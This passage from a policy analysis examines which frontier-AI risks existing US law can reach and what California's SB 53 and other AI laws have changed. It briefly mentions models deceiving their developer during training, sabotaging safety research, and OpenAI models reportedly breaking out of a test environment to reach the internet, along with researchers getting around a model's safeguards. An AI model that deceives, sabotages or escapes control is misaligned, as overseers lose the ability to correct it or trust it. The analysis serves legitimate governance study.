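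These are only five cases, and economists tend to study rules with good data. Inspections may look more effective than audits partly because injuries are easier to count than unfair rejections. Still, enforcement plausibly matters in its own right, since the California firms were under the same standards before they were inspected, and injuries fell only afterward.

New York may soon provide a test of how much enforcement matters for an AI rule. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department enforcing the city's hiring-audit law now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. If many more employers publish audits while the legal duty stays the same, stronger enforcement will be the most likely reason. The city would need more data to learn whether hiring has also become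 fairer, specifically selection rates for each job from before and after the change, including from employers that say the law doesn't cover them.

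## Which frontier and catastrophic risks can existing law not reach?

Economists have studied identity theft and workplace injuries, but nobody can study in the same way an AI-assisted pandemic or a model that its developer can no longer control. For these risks, an analyst has to start by asking who could legally require a frontier developer to act before the harm happens.

A gap in existing law is contingent if an agency could fill it with powers it already has but hasn't. It is structural if no official could fill it under existing law. The difference affects the baseline. If an agency has a 40% chance of imposing a duty on its own, a statute imposing the same duty adds on average only 60% of the duty's effect. For a structural gap that chance is zero, so the analyst subtracts only what developers would do voluntarily.

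### Gaps that an agency could fill

Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus may need DNA from a company that makes it to order. The US Department of Health and Human Services regulates who may hold and transfer the most dangerous pathogens. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum, cites a legal article arguing that the same statute would let the department make DNA companies check their orders against a list of known pathogens. The department has read its powers more narrowly. A screening rule would make an attack harder whichever chatbot the attacker used, including a foreign one, so it would leave less harm for an AI law to prevent.

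The FTC could also argue that releasing a powerful model without standard safety tests is an unfair practice, though it has shown little interest in doing so. It made a similar argument about careless security in its data-security cases, and most of the companies settled by agreeing to better security and outside audits. In several cases, the agency also made companies delete models they had built with illegally collected data.

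A contingent gap can also reopen. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the most powerful models on their training runs, security and safety test results. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for directing industry, and said it had begun requiring reports by January 2024. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025, which ended the reporting duty even though the Act had hardly changed. An AI statute therefore adds some protection against reversal, because a new president can't rescind it alone.

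The president could probably also use federal contracts to require safety tests from every developer that sells AI to the government, because courts usually accept contract conditions that have a reasonable connection to economical purchasing. A developer could avoid the tests by giving up the government's business. The government can also use its purchasing to discourage restrictions on AI. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models.

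### Gaps that come from how the law works

**An ordinary tort claim for damages requires someone who has been hurt.** In June 2026, security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said the method could make a cyber weapon work, while Anthropic said it exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Even if Sacks was right, no future victim could have sued for damages, because nobody had been hurt and nobody knew who would be. A compulsory test before release, with a power to delay the release, would fill this gap. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for something similar two days before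 the government acted. He wanted compulsory third-party tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

Even the richest developers could not pay full damages for the very worst harms. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion in February. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the state's attorney general seek damages for "critical harms", which began at mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Anthropic's value is 760 times that dollar minimum, but the company could not pay for a pandemic that cost several trillion dollars. Even a liability law written for frontier AI would therefore not secure full compensation for the largest harms. Compulsory insurance or a direct duty to take precautions would narrow this gap.

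**Copying or misuse can make causation hard to prove.** In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of copying its models' abilities this way. If a criminal then used the copy in an attack, a victim suing Anthropic would have to show which of the copy's abilities came from Claude, and that better safeguards would have prevented them from being copied. Anthropic would also argue that the criminal, not the model, caused the harm. A duty to check who customers are and keep records of suspicious use would preserve some of the evidence. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any who might be training a model useful for cyberattacks.

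**Diffuse victims.** *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a model that hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on, and an attack that makes systems built on it fail across the economy. If two million small businesses each lost $300, their losses would total $600 million, but hardly any would hire a lawyer. Class actions and state attorneys general already fill part of this gap, but there is still no one to notice the pattern. Requiring developers to monitor their deployed systems and report widespread failures to a regulator would address this.

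**No duty to disclose.** Existing law generally doesn't require a developer to tell the authorities that its model can do something dangerous, or that a disaster nearly happened. In spring 2026 Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model to the public and gave it to selected companies and the federal government so that they could prepare. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. Without the new state frontier laws, Anthropic could have kept this capability from the government. Securities law requires companies to tell investors about important financial risks, and the FTC can demand confidential information for an industry study, but only if someone at the agency thinks to ask.

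As with New York's bias audits, the prospect of lawsuits may even discourage disclosure, because a written record of a near miss would help a future plaintiff. A duty to report dangerous capabilities and near misses would probably work best with some limit on using the reports in court, although that limit would weaken lawsuits.

**Danger in training and internal use.** Product liability applies only once a company has supplied a product to someone, and consumer law applies only when there are consumers. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that some frontier risks may arise earlier. A model could learn to deceive its developer during training. The developer might then use it to build the next model or monitor the company's security, and the fault would spread. A spy on the staff could sabotage safety systems, or a foreign government could steal a secret training method and build powerful models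 of its own. A rule that applied only to released models would miss these risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead attach duties to the company, for example once it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Those duties could cover staff vetting, the protection of secrets and checks before the company uses a model internally.

**Developers abroad and open weights.** A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and remove its safeguards. Once the weights are published, no court order can retrieve every copy. If the developer is in another country and has no American business, damages may go unpaid, as Clearview's European fines have. American law could place duties on the websites and cloud companies that distribute or run such models in the United States, but that wouldn't stop someone from running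 a copy at home. Preventing foreign developers from publishing weights would take agreements between governments, which a domestic AI statute can't create.

### What officials can compel before harm

The Institute for Law & AI asked whether the US government could use existing powers to track and license AI chips and the training and release of frontier models. Its short answer was "no", but it examined eleven groups of powers that could each do part of the job. The summary below also covers tort, product and European data law.

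| Regime | What someone could compel from a developer before harm | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tort and product law | A court order to stop a public nuisance | Damages come only after an injury |
| Consumer law | Security measures, audits, deletion of models, information for studies | The likely injury must be to consumers |
| Sector and weapons law | Approval of medical uses, court orders against helping to make weapons | Covers particular uses, or people who know what they are helping with |
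| Data law | A halt to unlawful use of personal data, as Italy ordered for ChatGPT | Protects privacy, whatever the model's other dangers |
| Export controls | An immediate licence requirement for one named company | Mostly concerns foreign recipients, and exempts published software |
| Emergency powers | Reports on training and testing, limits on foreign transactions | Needs a link to national defence or a foreign threat |

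The weapons statutes would be hard to apply to AI developers. The government can ask a court to stop anyone from knowingly helping a group to develop a biological weapon, and a prosecutor might argue that releasing a model with dangerous biological skills is such help. But nobody has used these statutes against a general-purpose tool, and a developer that had tested its model and added safeguards would have a good argument that it did not act knowingly. The Atomic Energy Act would also be hard to apply. The Energy Department could in theory require a permit for any model that could work out secret bomb designs from public information, but free-speech objections would probably follow.

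Copyright law could stop a developer for reasons unrelated to safety. The memorandum discusses lawsuits over a collection of more than 100,000 books that OpenAI allegedly used for training. At the legal maximum of $150,000 per work, damages could exceed $15 billion, and a court could forbid the use of the books. That might halt large training runs for a while, whether or not they were dangerous.

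The memorandum ranked the Defense Production Act first. Section 705 lets the president collect information from industry, and Biden's reporting order seems to have relied on it. The Act also lets the president require companies to fill government contracts first and, in theory, allocate scarce materials, which might mean giving advanced chips only to companies that meet safety conditions. The memorandum called that unlikely, because no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. Another provision gives competitors a defence against antitrust suits when they make voluntary agreements that the president has approved. Developers could use it to agree on common safety standards or a slower pace of development.

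The Act now looks like a weaker foundation than it did in 2024. Most of its powers lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, before Congress extended them to September 2026. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that the administration turned to the Act again in October 2026 to raise fuel production, so the powers appear to have outlasted that extension. The power to collect information can expire, but the provision on voluntary agreements is permanent. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that, according to Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would let the president use the contract-priority power only in a declared emergency or disaster.

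In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act to make Anthropic drop limits on the use of Claude. An analyst who counts the Act as a safety power in the baseline should also count the chance that an administration uses it against safeguards.

Lawyers disagree about how far the Defense Production Act goes. The Institute for Law & AI thought that the public arguments against Biden's reporting order were legally dubious. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) concludes that the president can't force developers to hand over models for review under the Act, the main emergency-economic statute or the Communications Act. But these two views are compatible, because asking a company for its test results resembles the industry surveys the government has long run much more than seizing early access to its model does. A reporting duty is therefore the measure that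 existing emergency powers could most plausibly support.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency. In 2024 it seemed that the president could use it to set conditions on selling AI services abroad, or on foreign models sold in the United States. But the act exempts "informational materials", and in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs the administration had based on emergency powers. The challengers had relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great importance. A licensing scheme for frontier AI would invite the same objection.

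### The 18-day shutdown of Fable and Mythos

Export controls have proved stronger than most people expected. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for a particular export, without a public rulemaking. It had mostly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. On 12 June 2026 it sent one to Anthropic, requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that by 27 June the department had let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, and Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for releases.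 Public access to Fable returned on 30 June.

This is the best evidence that existing law can stop a frontier model before anyone is hurt. Ball and Frazier published their doubts about presidential power five weeks earlier and did not discuss export controls.

It is uncertain whether the order was lawful. People who use Fable over the internet see its answers but never its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department's own rules treat cloud computing as a service outside export control, and that the department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't alone count as releasing it. The department could reply that distillation makes access as good as a copy, but its rules already exempt one kind of software despite the similar risk that a determined engineer could reconstruct the source code. The House of Representatives passed a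 bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it. Legion LegalTech, a customer that had lost access, sued on 23 June.

The 2024 memorandum predicted that free speech would be the main legal obstacle to controls on models, but in June most of the argument was over the word "export".

Cutting off only foreigners is also an odd way to prevent a catastrophe. The order became a general shutdown only because Anthropic didn't check nationality. A developer that did could have kept serving Americans, including any who were planning an attack. The order would also have locked out the company's foreign researchers, some of whom it might have needed to fix the flaw. And a developer that publishes its weights falls under the exemption for published software. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's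 Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that open-weight models have so far avoided export licensing. The control is thus strongest over developers that keep their models on their own servers, where safeguards and monitoring are easiest to maintain.

The head of the export-control bureau told Congress that the order had no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that, without broader safety rules, the department may only be able to issue private orders to single companies. An estimate of the baseline should therefore include some chance of another such order, but should not assume that it would come in time or go to the right developer.

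The department has stronger legal authority to control hardware. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule closes a way around older limits on shipping chips and may slow some foreign developers, but it doesn't require anyone to train models more safely.

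### The case that the gaps are smaller than they look

Negligence law covers conduct as well as products. If a developer recklessly tested a dangerous model and it damaged an outsider's systems, the victim could sue even if the company had never sold the model. The threat of such a suit can lead developers to test more carefully before any harm occurs. Under public nuisance law, a court may also order someone to stop conduct that threatens public health or safety before mass injury occurs. Florida's suit against OpenAI already includes a nuisance claim.

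Officials can also interpret old powers broadly. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises administrations of both parties for using an ever-wider definition of national defence to subsidise favoured industries, but the same flexibility would help a president who wanted to act quickly on a dangerous model. Ball and Frazier suggest that if tests showed a coming model to be a serious hacking threat, the federal cybersecurity agency could use an existing emergency fund to help potential victims such as hospitals, towns and companies repair their systems before its release.

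Voluntary practice may cover much of what the law leaves out. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. If nearly every American frontier developer already submits to testing, a law requiring it adds little in an ordinary year.

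New statutes would also leave gaps. SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below that threshold. Rasser proposes a federal agency with 30 days to review each frontier model before release and a 72-hour emergency procedure. The agency could order anything from a patch to a temporary shutdown, a great improvement on June's choice between doing nothing and switching everything off. But a review before release would come too late to address dangers that arise during training, and neither Rasser's agency nor a duty based on company spending would bind a foreign developer with nothing to lose in America.

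These arguments weaken the claim that existing law is powerless, but most of them assume that someone outside the company knows about the danger. A court won't stop a training run as a nuisance without evidence, and the developer holds nearly all of it. Commerce acted in June because Amazon's chief executive happened to pass on his researchers' findings to a cabinet secretary. The 2 June order has no penalty for a developer that opts out and gives the government no power to delay a release, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains. The center that does the testing has roughly 30 staff. A duty to disclose dangerous capabilities and near misses may therefore add more than its modest requirements suggest, because it would give courts and agencies the evidence they need to use their existing powers.

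The table below shows whether each regime could make a developer reduce a risk. "Untested" means that officials could argue they have the power, but no settled precedent supports using it this way. A successful nuisance suit would change most of the first column to "reaches before harm".

| Risk | Tort and product law | Consumer law | Sector and weapons law | Data law | Export controls | Emergency powers |
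|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger gets help with a biological weapon from a US-hosted model | Only after harm | Reaches before harm (untested) | Reaches before harm (untested) | Not at all | Reaches before harm (untested) | Reaches before harm (untested) |
| A stranger uses a US-hosted model for a large cyberattack | Only after harm | Reaches before harm (untested) | Not at all | Not at all | Reaches before harm (untested) | Reaches before harm (untested) |
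| Small losses spread over millions of users | Only after harm | Reaches before harm | Reaches before harm (regulated uses) | Reaches before harm (personal data) | Not at all | Not at all |
| Theft of weights or training secrets | Only after harm | Reaches before harm (untested) | Not at all | Not at all | Reaches before harm (foreign staff only) | Reaches before harm (reports only) |
| Loss of control in training or internal use | Only after harm | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Reaches before harm (reports only) |
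| Weights published by a developer with no US business | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Reaches before harm (chips only) | Reaches before harm (untested) |

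## What have the frontier-AI laws changed so far?

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, giving us eleven months of evidence on how frontier developers respond to a disclosure law. The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied for five months longer. New York's and Illinois's laws don't start until 2027, so any effect so far comes from companies preparing for them.

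The laws have only slightly changed what leading developers publish, because most of them were already publishing safety frameworks. The laws have also added legal consequences for breaking a published promise, and reports that only governments can see.

### What the laws require

The three American statutes share most of their text. Each defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

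In the text that AGORA reproduces, SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework covering ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state a confidential summary of internal-use risks, normally every three months. Frontier developers below the $500 million revenue line have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

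| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25, or designated by the Commission |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, under the Code of Practice |
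| Outside checks | Disclose any | Disclose any | Yearly independent audit | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower rules | For safety staff | None | For safety staff | General EU directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |

The RAISE Act "harmonizes directly with existing rules", as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) put it, so a developer that complies in California has little left to do in New York. New York mostly adds enforcement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* puts a new office in the Department of Financial Services in charge of the law and makes large developers pay the office's costs. Enforcement of New York City's hiring law suffered because the responsible agency got no new money, so this provision could matter more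 than the RAISE Act's shorter reporting deadline.

Illinois goes further on verification. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to unredacted documents and bars them from having a financial interest in the developer or accepting a fee that depends on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days. The penalties in the table come from a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, which adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce them.

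The EU gives its regulator, the European Commission, the most power. Developers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The voluntary Code of Practice explains how to do this, and a company that follows it can more easily show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which none of the three American states can do. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

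The EU's rules also cover more models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites estimates from Epoch AI. As of May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that only three models, from xAI and OpenAI, exceeded the American threshold of 10^26 training operations. About fifteen more fell between the EU's threshold and the American one. Developers rarely disclose these figures, so the true number above the American threshold is probably higher, and outsiders can't be sure which models SB 53 covers.

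### What developers already did

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, companies at a summit in Seoul made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they couldn't keep within limits. Twenty companies eventually signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in February 2025, and xAI published a draft. All of this happened before the EU's duties began and Governor Newsom signed SB 53. In the formula, u0 for publishing a framework was close to 1 among the big American developers.

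The content was weaker. CSIS collects three outside ratings from before SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. SaferAI's highest score for the maturity of a company's risk management was 34%. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, gave Anthropic a B– for keeping its Seoul promises and the other leading companies a C or worse. All three groups campaign for safer AI and picked their own criteria, so the marks may be harsh. But they are hard to read as evidence that developers were already doing everything the frameworks described.

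Developers also published test results inconsistently. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, some weeks before publishing its model card, which reports a model's tests and limits. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card the following month. Developers chose for themselves which safety incidents to disclose.

CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by rulemaking, according to the California State Assembly, and would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. Amendments in September 2025 cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the internal-use assessments confidential, according to the California Legislature (2025). New York's legislators removed a ban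 on releasing models that posed too much risk. Each cut removed something that would have added to what developers were already doing.

### What is new since the laws began

| Change | Caused by law? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish documents written for the new laws, such as OpenAI's in May 2026 | Probably | OpenAI says the document aligns its practices with regulatory requirements |
| A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework | Yes | No such penalty existed |
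| California receives regular summaries of internal-use risks | Probably | No one asked for them before, but they are confidential |
| Anthropic withholds its Mythos model from the public, April 2026 | Probably not | No state law bars a risky release |
| Five developers agree to federal testing before release | Probably not | The agreements are voluntary, and two predate Mythos |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone, February 2026 | Probably not | SB 53 allowed the change |
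| Evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Unclear | No duty applied yet, but Illinois had just passed its audit law |

The first row needs splitting further, because two laws could have caused the change it describes. OpenAI's new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, sorts risks into cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but it is one of the four risks that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must assess. OpenAI therefore seems to have written the document at least as much for the EU rules as for SB 53. Crediting SB 53 with the whole document would leave the EU AI Act out of the baseline.

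Anthropic's withholding of Mythos is the change with the clearest safety benefit. CSIS points out that the decision fits the Seoul commitments and that a different company might have released Mythos. It also says no authority could have compelled Anthropic to withhold the model. That claim looks too strong given the Commerce Department's June letter, which led Anthropic to shut down two released models, but the claim is correct about the state laws.

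### Anthropic's pause promise

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if its safety measures weren't ready for a more capable model, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics were still citing that decision in November, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

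SB 53 had been in force for less than two months and did not prevent this change. The law lets a developer weaken its framework at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation had criticized it for setting no minimum safeguards. Even the duty to publish probably added nothing, because Anthropic would almost certainly have announced such a well-known change anyway.

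It's unclear whether the promise was ever legally binding. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. But SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a court might decide that the older policy counts too, though nobody has tested this.

Competition is a much likelier reason than the law for Anthropic's decision to drop the promise. The law could in principle have encouraged it, since a broken promise can now lead to a fine, but a $1 million fine is tiny next to what it would cost a frontier developer to stop training while its rivals carried on.

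### Evaluators inside the companies

In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group publishes independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

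No statute required either step. SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, and the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows its framework, whereas an embedded evaluator can look for dangers that the framework's writers missed.

The timing still makes the prospect of regulation a plausible cause. Pritzker had signed the audit law three months before Anthropic's announcement, and a draft federal bill also included audits. A company that expects compulsory audits has reason to get used to outsiders early. It may also want to show that voluntary scrutiny works, in the hope of a light audit law. Reputation and real concern about the models are just as plausible as motives, and there is no comparison group to separate them.

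Whatever their cause, these arrangements change the baseline for judging Illinois's compulsory audit. If outsiders are already checking the two companies in 2028, the audit will add less there than it would have in 2025. It will add more at developers without such arrangements, and it will protect against a company dismissing its evaluators after a bad report.

### The complaints against OpenAI

SB 53's main addition is that a developer must keep its promises, and the Midas Project has twice alleged that OpenAI didn't.

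The first complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The model was the first that OpenAI rated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the framework requires special safeguards meant to keep such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place.

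OpenAI replied that the safeguards are needed only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that the model lacked this ability, but conceded that it has no definitive test for it and relies on proxies. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

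The second complaint, in September, is simpler and concerns missing risk tiers. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to assign every new model a risk tier, from one to three, in each of four categories. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI assigned no tiers to GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It had instead assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover loss of control, even though OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet.

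OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This answers the charge that OpenAI neglected safety better than it answers the charge that it broke a rule, because the company wrote that it would assign tiers and, by Nolan and Forlini's account, it hadn't.

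In February the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation. No enforcement action under SB 53 is publicly known. Even if the state won on everything, the fines would be small. They would total at most $3 million if each of the three releases counted as one violation, and $12 million if every missing tier counted separately (3 releases × 4 categories × $1 million).

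The Midas Project would probably have complained even without SB 53, because it was already grading companies on their voluntary promises. Without the law, though, OpenAI could have answered that the framework was its own business. Now it has to argue that it complied, and a false statement about compliance would itself be a violation. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May with its specific tiers, probably wouldn't exist without a legal duty. However, the tiers hadn't appeared four months later, so at least this part of the framework had raised u1 for writing promises but not for keeping them.

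The two cases also suggest that developers might adapt by writing vaguer frameworks. OpenAI's defence in February depended on loose wording, and its trouble in September came from a precise commitment. If the next frameworks are vaguer, companies could keep a larger share of their promises while those promises provide less safety. Someone could check for this by comparing successive versions of the same framework and counting the commitments specific enough for an outsider to test.

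### Who can blow the whistle?

Most breaches are visible only to people inside a company, so the law relies heavily on employees to report them. Yet SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem isn't covered, and late amendments excluded contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that critics had sought stronger safeguards.

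California's Labor Code fills part of the gap. It already protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities, and SB 53 explicitly leaves that protection in place. Before 2026, an engineer who revealed that a company was ignoring its safety framework might have had no breach of law to report. Ignoring the framework is now a breach, so the Labor Code covers the report. It still leaves out contractors, as well as ordinary employees who report a danger that breaks no rule.

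California's SB 53 adds a good deal of protection for safety staff. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and brief directors every quarter. SB 53 already requires the anonymous channel that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine presents as an Illinois improvement on California's law.

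New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity. The omission probably matters less than it seems, because New York's general labour law already protects employees and many independent contractors who report a breach of law or a substantial danger to public safety. That older law's whistleblower protection covers more people than California's new statute does.

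### What the reviewers conclude

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) judge the law mainly as a way to collect evidence for later policy. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and officials check them. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a "critical first step", but say that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research. Several contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the incident reports, so their assessment is well informed but not entirely detached.

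John Bailey reaches a similar verdict in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation. Bailey considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Bailey's colleague Bronwyn Howell is less convinced that the frontier deserves so much attention, and argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026) that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters just as much. Howell's argument concerns r, the share of harm that the frontier laws cover, and is persuasive for unfair hiring or bad medical advice but much less so for a stolen model.

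Critics also object to the definition of a frontier model. A fixed compute threshold misses some dangerous small models and can burden fairly harmless models, so the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that the definition should change over time. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only legislators can adopt them.

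CSIS is the most sceptical about results. It doubts that even compulsory versions of the shared measures would be enough against catastrophic risks, and thinks the case for a legal duty to withhold dangerous models will grow. None of these reviews estimates how much harm SB 53 has prevented. The first official data should arrive around 1 January 2027, when California is due to begin publishing yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports. A summary with no incidents would be hard to interpret, because SB 53 counts most incidents only after someone has been hurt.

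### Is a binding promise a gain in itself?

Supporters can defend the laws without showing that the laws have changed much yet. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, published in Transformer, a New York legislator behind the act argues that any company that takes longer over safety than its rivals is at a competitive disadvantage, and that developers have already failed to meet voluntary commitments. The Federation of American Scientists adds that outsiders may not be able to tell whether companies follow voluntary standards.

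A hypothetical example shows how the benefit of a law could grow over time. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance each year of quietly abandoning an expensive safety measure, and the threat of enforcement halves that to 10%. After one year, the measure has an 80% chance of surviving without the law and a 90% chance with it, a difference too small to detect among a handful of companies. After five years, the chances are 33% and 59% (0.8^5 and 0.9^5), so a first-year study would miss most of the benefit.

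This argument applies only to promises that companies would rather break quietly than withdraw publicly, because the law allows them to withdraw a promise in the open, as Anthropic did with its pause promise. There are probably many such promises, because withdrawing one attracts critics. The argument also depends on a credible threat of enforcement, and after two public complaints and no known case, developers may reasonably think a fine is quite unlikely. A single successful prosecution over the missing risk tiers would strengthen the argument more than another state copying the statute.

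### How a federal law would change the estimate

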